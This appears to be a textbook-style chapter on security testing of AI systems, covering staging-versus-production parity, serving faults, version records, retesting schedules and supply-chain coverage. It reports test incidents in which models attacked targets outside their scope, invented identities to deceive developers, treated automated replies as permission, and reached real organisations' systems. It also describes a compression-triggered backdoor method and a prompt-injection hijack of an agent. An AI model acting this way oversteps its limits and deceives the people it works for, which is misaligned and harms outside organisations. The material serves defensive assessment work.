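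Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked one large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice of tokens turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

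Rounding of this kind can push an answer either way, so it probably has little effect on how often attacks succeed on average. But it makes one failed attempt in staging weak evidence that the same attempt would fail in production. A fault in the software that runs the model can shift the average much more.

### Faults in serving that tests missed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had three such faults at once in August and September 2025. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how each fault degraded the models' answers.

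One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. On Amazon's cloud service, the share never rose above 0.18%. Someone who tested through Amazon, or who happened to reach the right servers, would probably have seen nothing wrong.

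Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, and some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault began with rounding. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because part of the calculation ran in 16 bits and part in 32, and the two parts could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they repaired the mismatch and removed the workaround, without knowing that it had also been hiding an error in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations.

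This fault would have been very hard to catch in staging. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final scores barely changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could look at. Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

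Anthropic reported poorer answers, not successful attacks, but dropping probable tokens could also affect refusals. If the most probable next token starts a refusal and the software drops it, the model will start its answer some other way. An assessor who had tested the same weights on a server without this fault would have had no warning.

Outsiders can check for such differences without access to the servers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercially hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. They sent the same prompts to both and tested whether the hosted answers resembled each other more than they resembled the reference answers. They then repeatedly shuffled the labels marking each answer as hosted or reference, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Eleven of the 31 hosted versions differed from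 the reference by more than chance could explain.

A test like this detects a difference but doesn't show its cause or whether the hosted version is less safe. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) later showed that methods that use only the text of the answers have difficulty detecting small changes such as mild compression. Token probabilities reveal more, but many services do not give them to customers. An assessor working for the company can ask for them in both environments.

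Attackers can also exploit compression. Egashira and colleagues, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), trained models that behaved well at full precision and badly once compressed. Compression rounds many nearby values of a weight to the same stored value. The team first trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing its compressed value. Then they retrained the model to behave well, keeping every weight within those limits. Compressing the retrained model brought back the bad behaviour, which included writing insecure code. An assessment that tests only the full model can therefore miss bad behaviour in the compressed model that is deployed.

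### What a test without safeguards supports

Assessors sometimes make staging differ from production on purpose. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, it switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to detect and block hacking, to see what the model would do without them.

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security exercise in a simulated environment and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

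The figure supports a claim about the model under those conditions. GPT-6 Astra could complete such an attack, and sometimes did so without being asked. Instructions alone did not reliably stop it. Even after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

The test result does not show that 29.2% of comparable runs of the released product would end in an attack. To estimate that, we would have to multiply how often the model tries an attack by how often the safeguards fail to stop it. If they stopped nine attacks in ten, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 2.9%, and if they stopped 99 in 100, to about 0.3%. A test with the classifiers off does not measure how often the safeguards fail. Even multiplying the two rates may give too low an estimate, because a model that is blocked can try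 another route.

Human oversight also differed from production. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic. A real supervisor might have refused, or clicked "approve" without reading the request. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, which AISI named as the main limitation of its results.

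OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible tasks, also without production safeguards, and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both results can be correct because the tasks and environments differed, and neither shows which model follows restrictions more reliably in general. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added to its limitations section that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

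Safeguards in production can make a real fault look harmless. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team had early access and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team found two security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them impossible to exploit.

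They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through text it read. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. If the team had dismissed the flaws on the assumption that production would stop them, OpenAI would have missed a serious fault. Assessors who find a fault in staging should therefore test it against the production safeguards before lowering its rating.

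### The case for testing on the live system

The surest way to test a system with its real permissions, filters and staff is to attack it in production. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by their authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. "Threat-led" means that the testers imitate attackers who might target the firm. They must work on the live systems that support its critical functions.

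Such a test covers people as well as software. Only a small group at the firm knows about it, so the security staff have to treat the intrusion as real. A staging test can show that an alarm goes off, but not whether anyone on duty would act on it.

But a live test might stop payments, corrupt records or expose customers' data to the testers. The EU rule therefore requires firms to control the risks to data, equipment and services. Testing a cloud supplier could also harm customers who never agreed to a test. If separate tests would create that risk, the rule lets several financial firms that share the supplier arrange a joint one.

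How much harm a live test of WhatsApp's summaries could do depends on the attack. Testers could create a group from their own phones, fill it with invented messages and have a new member plant instructions for the model. Only the invented messages would be at risk. But a hostile host program, like the one Hess and colleagues used in their test environment, might expose real conversations if it worked on a live server.

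The design of the service also makes live tests less informative. Meta is not supposed to be able to steer a known user to a particular machine, so the testers could not choose which server answered them. If one server in 50 had a wrong setting and each request went to a random server, 50 requests would all miss it about 36% of the time. And because the service aims to keep nothing after a request, the testers would have few records to help explain an odd result.

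### Isolated tests that reached real organisations

Keeping a test away from production protects outsiders only if the separation works. After OpenAI's models got out of one of its cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. In July 2026 it found three incidents, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, where a model had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations.

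The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the three incidents covered six runs, and that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) lists the models involved as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

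Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a spot check of a few hundred transcripts would probably have found none of them. Telling the models that the environment was simulated may even have made things worse, since it gave them a reason to regard any system they met as a legitimate target.

AISI also had an incident that same month, although it had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

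AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not built real-time monitoring for the runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. An error in one task had also made it look impossible to solve within the rules in some runs, but the agent misbehaved on some correctly written tasks too.

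Both cases require a barrier that does not depend on what the model believes or chooses to do. AISI now requires a reason for every decision to allow internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Testers can also check the isolation before they start by trying, from inside the environment, to reach an outside address they own. If any connection gets through, the environment is not isolated, even if the contract or the prompt describes it as isolated.

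### A worked parity test

A parity test runs the same attacks in staging and in production to see whether the results differ. Suppose the assessors try 200 attacks in each. Two succeed in staging (1%) and eight in production (4%), so production looks four times as vulnerable.

Fisher's exact test asks how easily chance could produce such a gap. It assumes for the sake of argument that the environment makes no difference. Ten of the 400 attempts succeeded, and if we dealt all 400 results at random into two equal groups, the chance that exactly *k* of the successes would land in the staging group is

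C(200, *k*) × C(200, 10 − *k*) / C(400, 10),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 0.09% for no successes in staging, 0.91% for one and 4.25% for two. Together they make about 5.2%. Chance could just as easily have favoured staging, so a two-sided test doubles the figure. The result is *p* ≈ 0.105, or roughly one in ten. By the common convention that *p* should be below 0.05, the assessors have not shown that the environments differ.

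A fourfold difference can remain unproven because it rests on only ten successes. If the environments are equally vulnerable, each success is equally likely to occur in either one, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 happens about 11% of the time. The 390 failures add almost nothing to the comparison. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to nearly 40, so production might be slightly safer than staging or dozens of times more vulnerable.

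The team would be just as wrong to conclude that the environments match. If the same rates continued over 400 attacks in each environment (4 successes against 16), *p* would fall to about 0.01. If the true rates were 1% and 4%, the team would need almost 500 attacks in each environment to have an 80% chance of getting *p* below 0.05.

The assessors can learn more from the same 400 attempts if they record which attacks succeeded in each environment. Suppose that both attacks that worked in staging also worked in production. Then six attacks gave different results, and all six succeeded only in production. If the environment made no difference, the chance that all six would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If instead the two staging successes had failed in production, with the same totals, ten attacks would have given different results, eight in one direction and two in the other.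 The chance of a split at least this uneven would again be 11%. The assessors should choose the paired comparison before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to report whichever test looks better.

Both calculations assume that the attacks are reasonably independent. Two hundred small rewordings of one prompt may all succeed or fail together, in which case they provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent attacks.

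The eight attacks that worked in production are faults, whatever the value of *p*. The test helps the team judge how far to trust everything else it learned in staging. An unclear result is a good reason to examine the settings. If production runs a compressed model or lacks one of the filters, the assessors can change that one thing in staging and repeat the attacks.

### Choosing where to test

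Some tests belong only in staging, including attacks that might destroy data, attacks from a hostile host, and tests of a model with its safeguards off. In staging, the team can also repeat a failed attack many times and inspect the machine to see why it failed.

Production is the better place for a test that can harm only the testers, such as an attempt to make the live service leak messages from accounts they control. It is also the only place to find out how the real staff respond. A company whose failure would harm many people has a stronger case for accepting some risk from testing in production, which is roughly the EU's reasoning about banks.

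Most assessments would do best to combine testing in staging and production, starting with a comparison of their settings. The client lists the precision, batch sizes, chips, filters, permissions and tools in each environment, and the assessors check the list against the machines. This takes little effort and can reveal a missing filter without running any attacks. The assessors then run their full set of attacks in staging and repeat the harmless ones in production, a few at first, with a named person who can stop the test.

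In production, the team should repeat the attacks that worked in staging and a random sample of those that failed. Repeating only the successful attacks, as a team short of time will want to do, would show which of them production stops, but it could not reveal a fault that staging had hidden.

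## Recording component versions and deciding when to test again

Even if staging matches production on the day of a test, engineers will keep changing both. The WhatsApp service changed considerably before most people could read about its assessments. Hess and colleagues tested it in February 2025, and Bakos Lang and colleagues worked from a snapshot of the code taken at the start of their review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which presents the "now-public" audit to a general audience, appeared in April 2026, 14 months after the February tests.

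By then, Meta's repairs alone had changed the system. To fix faults that Hess and colleagues had reported, Meta replaced the software that starts the shielded machines, moved the language model from PyTorch to vLLM, a different serving package, and upgraded the Mbed TLS encryption library from version 2.28.3 to 3.6.0. Hess's team had far less time to check the repairs than it had for the original work. The repairs probably made the service safer, but they also added code that nobody had tested in February.

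To judge whether an old result still applies, someone has to compare the system the assessors tested with the one running now. This requires a version record, which is a list of the exact components tested.

### What a version record contains

Software suppliers often label versions "latest" or "stable". A supplier can move the label to a new file at any time, so two people who install "latest" a week apart may get different versions. If a report lists the tested version only as "latest", readers can't tell which one the team tested.

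A version number is better, but companies sometimes modify software without changing its version number. WhatsApp's servers, for example, used what Hess and colleagues call "an internally patched variant of OpenSSL 1.1.1x". An outsider who knew only the number could not have told which known faults Meta had already fixed. A hash is more dependable because it changes whenever the file does.

| Component | What to record | A change that could matter |
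|---|---|---|
| The company's own code | The commit, an identifier for one exact state of the source code | A developer removes a check on incoming messages |
| Container, a program packaged with the files it needs | Its digest, which is a hash of the package | A routine rebuild brings in a different library |
| Model weights | A hash that covers every file and its name | Further training weakens the model's refusals |
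| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | A hash of its files and the version of its code | A forbidden word splits differently and passes a filter |
| Chat template, the pattern that joins instructions and messages into one text | The full text and a hash | The markers that separate the operator's text from the user's disappear |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | The full text and a hash | Someone deletes a rule about links |
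| Numerical precision | The number format and any compression method | Compression brings out behaviour absent from the full model |
| Libraries | Version and hash of each, including those that other libraries bring in | A new release contains malicious code |
| Drivers and firmware | Version, with signed evidence where the hardware provides it | A server returns to firmware with a known hole |
| Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each connected tool does | The full text and the tool's version | A supplier hides an instruction to the model in the description |
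| Guard models, which check what goes into or comes out of the main model | The same details as for the main model, plus the score at which they block | Someone raises the blocking score and more attacks get through |
| Hosted model, which runs on a supplier's servers | The dated name, the supplier, the region and the time of the test | The supplier retires the tested version |
| Settings loaded at startup | The full text, or the rule that limits them | A setting makes the server load different code |

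A hash is useful only if it covers everything that affects behaviour. To make a hash for a folder of prompts, Meta's system hashed the contents of each file, sorted the results by file name and hashed that list, which did not include the names. Hess and colleagues describe a folder with one prompt for long conversations and one for short ones. An insider could rename the files so that the server used the prompt for short conversations in long ones, without changing the folder's hash.

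The same trick could have been worse with model weights. An insider could add a malicious file that the server ignored, wait for reviewers to ignore it too, and then rename it so that the server loaded it as the model. The team advised Meta to pack each folder into a single file and hash that file. Meta left the issue open and replied that these private files could not contain code that would run without a check.

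Startup settings are also easy to leave out. Attestation did not cover the file of settings, such as network addresses, that the host gave each of WhatsApp's shielded machines at startup. Both teams noticed this gap, but Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low because it would let someone change addresses and port numbers unnoticed. Hess and colleagues rated it high because the file could also contain LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes a program load extra code as it starts. An insider could have used it to run an altered program without changing the attested hash.

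Meta could not easily attest the addresses because they change too often. Instead, the shielded machine now accepts only settings on a fixed list, each at most 50 characters long and with no special characters. Other companies can also handle fast-changing settings by recording the rule that limits them and testing whether the system enforces it.

The version record also has to come from a trustworthy source. The WhatsApp app used to accept whatever firmware version a chip reported. According to Trail of Bits, it now checks the version against the chip's certificate from AMD and rejects versions below a minimum written into the app.

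Finally, somebody has to keep the files, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but cannot recreate it. If a company deletes an old model, nobody can examine it after an incident. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that Meta deposit its private model and prompts with a third party so that, if doubts arose later, it could prove exactly what the shielded machines had been running.

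### When a supplier changes a hosted model

A company that rents a model over the internet never holds the weights, so it cannot hash them and has to identify the model by the supplier's name for it. Many suppliers offer a general name that points to the newest version and a dated name that is supposed to stay on one version until the supplier retires it. The company should test the dated name and use the same one in production.

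A model can change substantially while keeping the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without changing its name, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

Even a dated model name usually identifies only the weights. The supplier may still change its filters, chips or serving software. The faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 showed how much serving software can affect a model's answers.

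Customers can collect some evidence themselves by storing the time of each test, the model name they requested, any version details the service returned, the settings and the complete answers. Each week they can send the same few hundred prompts and compare the new answers with the stored ones, much as Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared hosted models with published weights. Some of the prompts should be attacks that the model refused during the assessment, because its refusals could weaken without any change in its answers to ordinary questions.

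If the answers shift, the customer learns that something changed between two dates, but not what. The sensible response is to treat the security results as doubtful from the last date the answers matched, and to ask the supplier what changed.

This kind of monitoring will miss changes that affect few requests. Anthropic's routing error at first sent 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. In a set of 200 prompts, fewer than two would have been misrouted on average, too few to stand out. A contract that requires the supplier to announce changes to both its filters and its weights in advance gives better protection, if the supplier keeps to it.

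### How a result goes out of date

An assessment most obviously goes out of date when a component changes, and even a component with a clean history can change for the worse. The package postmark-mcp let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tools to language models. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the first fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package author's server. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

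An assessor who examined version 1.0.15 could have correctly found nothing wrong. Recording that version and its hash, and refusing anything that didn't match, would have kept a company's email private. A company that installed new versions automatically would have begun leaking email without noticing, because messages still reached their intended recipients and the tool would have passed a test of whether it worked.

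A result can also go out of date while every hash stays the same, when somebody discovers a fault that was there all along. Hess and colleagues had objected to how Meta's servers loaded model weights, because the files could contain code. As a short-term fix, they recommended using PyTorch's "weights_only" option, which is supposed to load the numbers and refuse any code, or updating to PyTorch 2.6, where the option is on by default.

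The team delivered its draft report on 4 March 2025. In April PyTorch's developers disclosed a fault in that same option, CVE-2025-32434, which allowed a specially made file to run code even with "weights_only" switched on in versions up to 2.5.1. A company that had turned on the option but kept its old version of PyTorch would have wrongly believed it was safe. Meta's production service had stopped loading weights this way by the time the team finished checking the repairs in May.

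PyTorch 2.6 already included the fix when it came out in January, about three months before the disclosure. During those months, a cautious company might have stayed on version 2.5.1 because its assessors had tested it. Freezing components protects against a malicious release like that of postmark-mcp, but it also preserves old faults, including those nobody has announced yet.

Results also become outdated when a company puts a system to a new use. When Bakos Lang and colleagues examined WhatsApp's summariser, it received only text, so the image-based attack they warned about was not yet possible. If Meta added images, the earlier assessment would not become wrong, but it would no longer cover the attacks users faced.

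Adding images would require a model that accepts them, so a version record would show the change. Other new uses would not appear there. Suppose a company tests a summariser on group chats, then uses it on email with the same weights and prompt. An attacker previously had to get into a group, but anyone can send an email. The record should therefore also state who can supply text to the model, what the model can do, and what happens to its answers.

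### Approvals that expire automatically

A company can write an expiry date into its software so that an old version expires even if nobody remembers to withdraw it. Meta did this after Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app never checked the date on Cloudflare's signed approval of a software version.

When the team tested the repair on 10 April 2025, the app rejected any signed approval dated more than 90 days earlier. The limit applied to the machine image, the container, the model and the prompts.

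Such a check needs a reliable clock. The phone uses its own, but the shielded machines also check one another, and they get their time from the host. A malicious host could set the clock back to make an expired approval look current. Meta solved this by having each shielded machine use the later of its own clock's time and the time in the phone's request. A host can still set the clock forward, but that only makes approvals expire early and stops the service.

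Hess and colleagues, who reported the same fault, give a different figure. According to their review of the repairs in April and May, approvals for machine images expire after three weeks. Meta may have shortened the limit after 10 April, or the two teams may have looked at different settings.

Suppose Cloudflare signs an image on 1 March and a researcher publishes a security hole in it the next day. An attacker who kept the signed approval could use the image until 30 May under a 90-day limit, or until 22 March under a three-week limit. An app update that blocked the image could take up to three months to reach users, so in the worst case a 90-day limit is hardly faster. Unlike the update, though, the limit works even if nobody at Meta knows about the hole.

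Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that website certificates commonly have limits of about a week, and Hess and colleagues suggested 24 hours. A shorter limit leaves the attacker less time but makes the service more fragile. With a 24-hour limit, a two-day fault in the signing system would stop every summary.

The limit applies to the age of the signature, though, so a company can have a program automatically re-sign the same software every day, however old its last assessment is. To make the expiry force a new review, the company could require a named person to confirm before each renewal that no known fault affects the software and that the last assessment still covers it.

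### How fast a tested system changes

Suppose a system has 40 components, each with a 5% chance of changing in any week, and the changes are independent. The chance that one component stays the same for a week is 0.95, so the chance that all 40 do is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The set of component versions that the assessors tested has a 13% chance of staying unchanged for a week. The chance that it stays unchanged through a four-week assessment is 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 0.03%, unless the client freezes the test environment.

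Real components are rarely independent. Suppose the 40 come in eight groups of five, and each group has a 5% chance of being updated together in a given week. The chance of a week without changes then rises to 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty with estimates of the harm AI might do. Most treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, but modelling the connections is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five inputs to 45 for ten.

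Nobody can repeat a full assessment after every change, and they seldom need to. Most changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake, moving a button or making a report load faster, don't affect security. Someone has to pick out the few that do, and they can't reliably judge this by the size of the change.

For example, Hess and colleagues pointed out that the WhatsApp tokenizer looks up pieces of the user's text in a table, and that a malicious host can observe which parts of memory a shielded machine is using. The host might therefore be able to work out the words. The tokenizer uses a fast lookup method with no secret key, which makes the words much easier to guess than the standard method would. The researchers did not try the attack, and Meta left the issue open. A programmer who swapped one lookup method for the other would probably describe it as a change in speed, even though it would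 also change how easily a host could guess the words.

General severity scores can be misleading too. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta continuously scans its third-party software for published faults and requires its engineers to deal with any that score 4 or more out of 10. But a fault that leaks secrets through tiny differences in timing often gets a low score, because on an ordinary server the attacker would first need access to the machine. In the WhatsApp design, the attacker may be the person who runs the machine. Hess and colleagues therefore advised the team responsible for the shielded machines to set its own priorities. Meta kept a version of OpenSSL with one such low-scoring fault because the newest version was significantly slower and Meta knew of no practical attack.

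Engineers reviewing a change can ask whether it affects who can send input to the model, what the model can reach, what keeps users' data separate, or any checks meant to stop attacks. If they cannot tell, they should assume it does. They should always assume this for new weights, because nobody can tell how a model's behavior will change by comparing its old and new weights.

The engineers will still misjudge some changes. The 40 components in the example produce about 104 changes a year. Suppose one change in 50, or about two a year, matters to security, and the engineers send 90% of the important changes and 10% of the harmless ones for retesting. They will order about 12 retests a year and miss an important change in roughly one year out of five.

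### Calendar dates and events

A company can retest at fixed intervals or in response to events. Testing at fixed intervals is simple to enforce and catches changes that no one recorded or that someone wrongly dismissed. But if a company tests once a year, a dangerous change will go untested for six months on average. Retesting in response to an event is faster, if someone notices the event and understands that it matters.

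Most rules therefore combine the two. The table compares the payment-card industry's security standard (PCI DSS, version 4.0.1), the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the code to show that they meet the AI Act.

| Rule | At fixed intervals | After an event |
|---|---|---|
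| Payment-card standard | Attack tests at least every 12 months; scans for known faults at least every three months | Both, after any significant change |
| EU financial rules | Tests of systems that support critical functions at least once a year, except at the smallest firms; live attack tests at least every three years at selected firms | A risk assessment after each major change to networks or information systems |
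| EU code for general-purpose AI | An updated safety report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | An updated report when the developer has reason to think that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds |

Everything in the right-hand column depends on words such as "significant" and "major". The payment-card standard gives examples, including new hardware or software, a change in how card data flows and a change of supplier. These examples suit a payment system well, but a company would have to decide for itself whether a new system prompt counts as new software.

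The EU code for AI addresses the problem more directly. Its examples of reasons for a new report include further training, access to additional tools and a material change in how people use the model. One exception to the six-month update applies when the model's abilities, tendencies and connections have not changed, which is reasonable because the developer would have little new to report. With that exception, only the requirement to report after certain events covers the PyTorch fault, where people learned something new about a component that had not changed.

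These rules give more guidance on when to look again than on how. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU code requires "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and that experts disagree on what they are. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk and governance. It covers a wider subject than security assessments, estimates of how AI might contribute to catastrophes such as a major cyberattack, but these estimates go out of date for similar reasons.

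According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed defence. Attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month. Researchers could build those reactions into the model, which would add many more uncertain numbers, or keep the model simple and replace it often. Workshop participants feared that the field had too few people and too little money to keep up, and they considered validation and updating among the field's least developed parts.

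A company with a limited budget faces the same choice, and frequent simple checks are probably the better option. It can run automatic tests after every change and have engineers review each change to the parts that protect users. Outside assessors can then look once a year for whatever the company missed. If a fault is published in a component on the version record, the company should run a check straight away, even if no test is due.

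### Checks between full assessments

The check that takes the least work is a regression test, which repeats an earlier test to see whether an old fault has returned. Hess and colleagues recommended a set of these tests after they altered a private file and the machine still started. The tests would alter each kind of protected file in turn and confirm that the machine would not start or that the phone would not connect. Trail of Bits adds that such tests, which check how a system responds when something goes wrong, could have caught many of the faults found in the audit.

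Testers need to repeat each attack on a language model. If an attack works 4% of the time, they need 74 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Even then, regression tests cover only attacks that someone has already thought of, so a model can learn to refuse every prompt in the set and still be vulnerable to a new one.

In a narrow follow-on review, people who can invent new attacks examine only one part of the system. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to commission one on the attestation of its graphics processors once that work was complete. They also recommended that Meta set a maximum delay between approving a new machine image and publishing it. If Meta had to keep an image private for longer, for example because it fixed an undisclosed flaw, they recommended that an independent reviewer examine the changes and report publicly on them.

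Good design can make narrow reviews easier. Meta planned to put its applications in containers inside the shielded machines, partly so that researchers would not have to re-examine the whole machine whenever an application changed. Hess and colleagues supported the aim but found that using containers changed the security of the whole system. An attacker who broke out of a container might be able to hide the break-in by making the machine issue false attestations. Someone who reviewed only the application or only the machine could easily have missed this risk.

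The team also suggested giving each image a security version number. A container could run only if its number was at least as high as that of the machine running it, so a new machine would not run a container with a known fault. If engineers raise the number only when an older version has become unsafe, the number distinguishes security changes from other changes, but only for faults that somebody has recognised.

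Narrow reviews are weakest where components affect each other. For example, a reviewer who looked only at Anthropic's repair of its rounding mismatch would have found the repair correct and missed the separate error that the old workaround had been hiding.

A newer proposal is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same commitment for his company.

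Evaluators in that position could learn of a change before its release and ask the engineers who made it what else it might affect. An outside team that visits once a year has to reconstruct this information from documents. How much the evaluators working with the engineers achieve will depend on whether they can see the version records and run their own tests, and whether anyone has to act on their objections. They may also come to share the engineers' assumptions, which is a reason to keep commissioning outside assessments.

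Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would also see little of what happens after the company releases a model. If a hospital connects the model to its patient records, or installs a malicious email tool alongside it, the change happens in the hospital's own systems, so the hospital needs its own version record and retesting plan.

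## Covering the supply chain when not every variant can be tested

A version record describes one variant of a system, which is one combination of component versions. The company may run a different variant next month, and another company using the same software may never run the recorded one. Most components come from the supply chain, meaning the outside code, models, data, hardware and services from which a company builds its system. Assessors have time to test only a few of the variants that the supply chain makes possible, so they need a way to choose which ones to test and some other protection against the rest.

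### How large the supply chain is

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured the software behind a typical AI system. They chose 48 open-source projects, each with documented use in production, that together do every job from collecting training data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that a project needs to work. Those packages need further packages, and when the researchers followed the chain to its end they reached 11,508.

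The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages add another 309 million, so a company that chooses a project takes in, on average, nearly four times as much code that it did not choose.

The true number of packages is probably higher than 11,508, because the researchers counted only direct dependencies for projects written in C and C++, and their method could not detect software that a program loads while running, such as graphics drivers. But few companies would run all 48 projects. The study measured size and not faults, so it does not estimate how many of the packages are dangerous.

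Trained models are part of the supply chain too. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that an automated scanner had flagged as unsafe, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, and found 3,757 of these models (22%) named in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Developers had also built 419 new models from flagged ones, and 1,239 public apps on Hugging Face named at least one flagged model.

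One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps. Other people had trained 24 more models from it, and only four of those had moved to a file format that cannot carry code.

A program can name a model without ever loading it. The flagged model with the most mentions was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The search also missed any name that a program assembles while running, and the scanner may have flagged safe models or missed unsafe ones. When Nguyen and colleagues read a smaller sample of the code closely, they identified 554 places where it loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for the reported weakness. In 553 of them, no suitable safeguard was active. They did not run the code, so they cannot say how many of these places an attacker could exploit.

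### Counting variants and covering pairs

Suppose a system has 12 components and each has four versions in use. The number of variants is

4¹² = 16,777,216.

Testing every variant for one hour each, day and night, would take about 1,900 years. That estimate assumes only twelve components. If each of the 11,508 packages had only two versions, the number of variants would have 3,465 digits.

Many accidental faults depend on only one or two components. For example, a new driver may crash with an old model server, whatever the other components are. To find this fault, a team needs only one test that includes both the driver and the server, and a single test can check many such pairs at once.

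The table shows this for three components, each with an old and a new version. There are eight variants, but four tests are enough to include every pair of versions from different components.

| Test | Model server | Driver | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of old and new. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. In a covering array of strength *t*, every combination of values of any *t* components appears at least once. This one has strength 2 and does not include the variant in which all three components are new, so testing it would miss a fault that needs all three new versions.

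The 12 components form 66 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of versions, which makes 1,056 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, so the team needs at least 1,056 / 66 = 16 tests. Sixteen tests are enough only for five components or fewer, because with more than five, no set of tests can cover every combination without repeating some.

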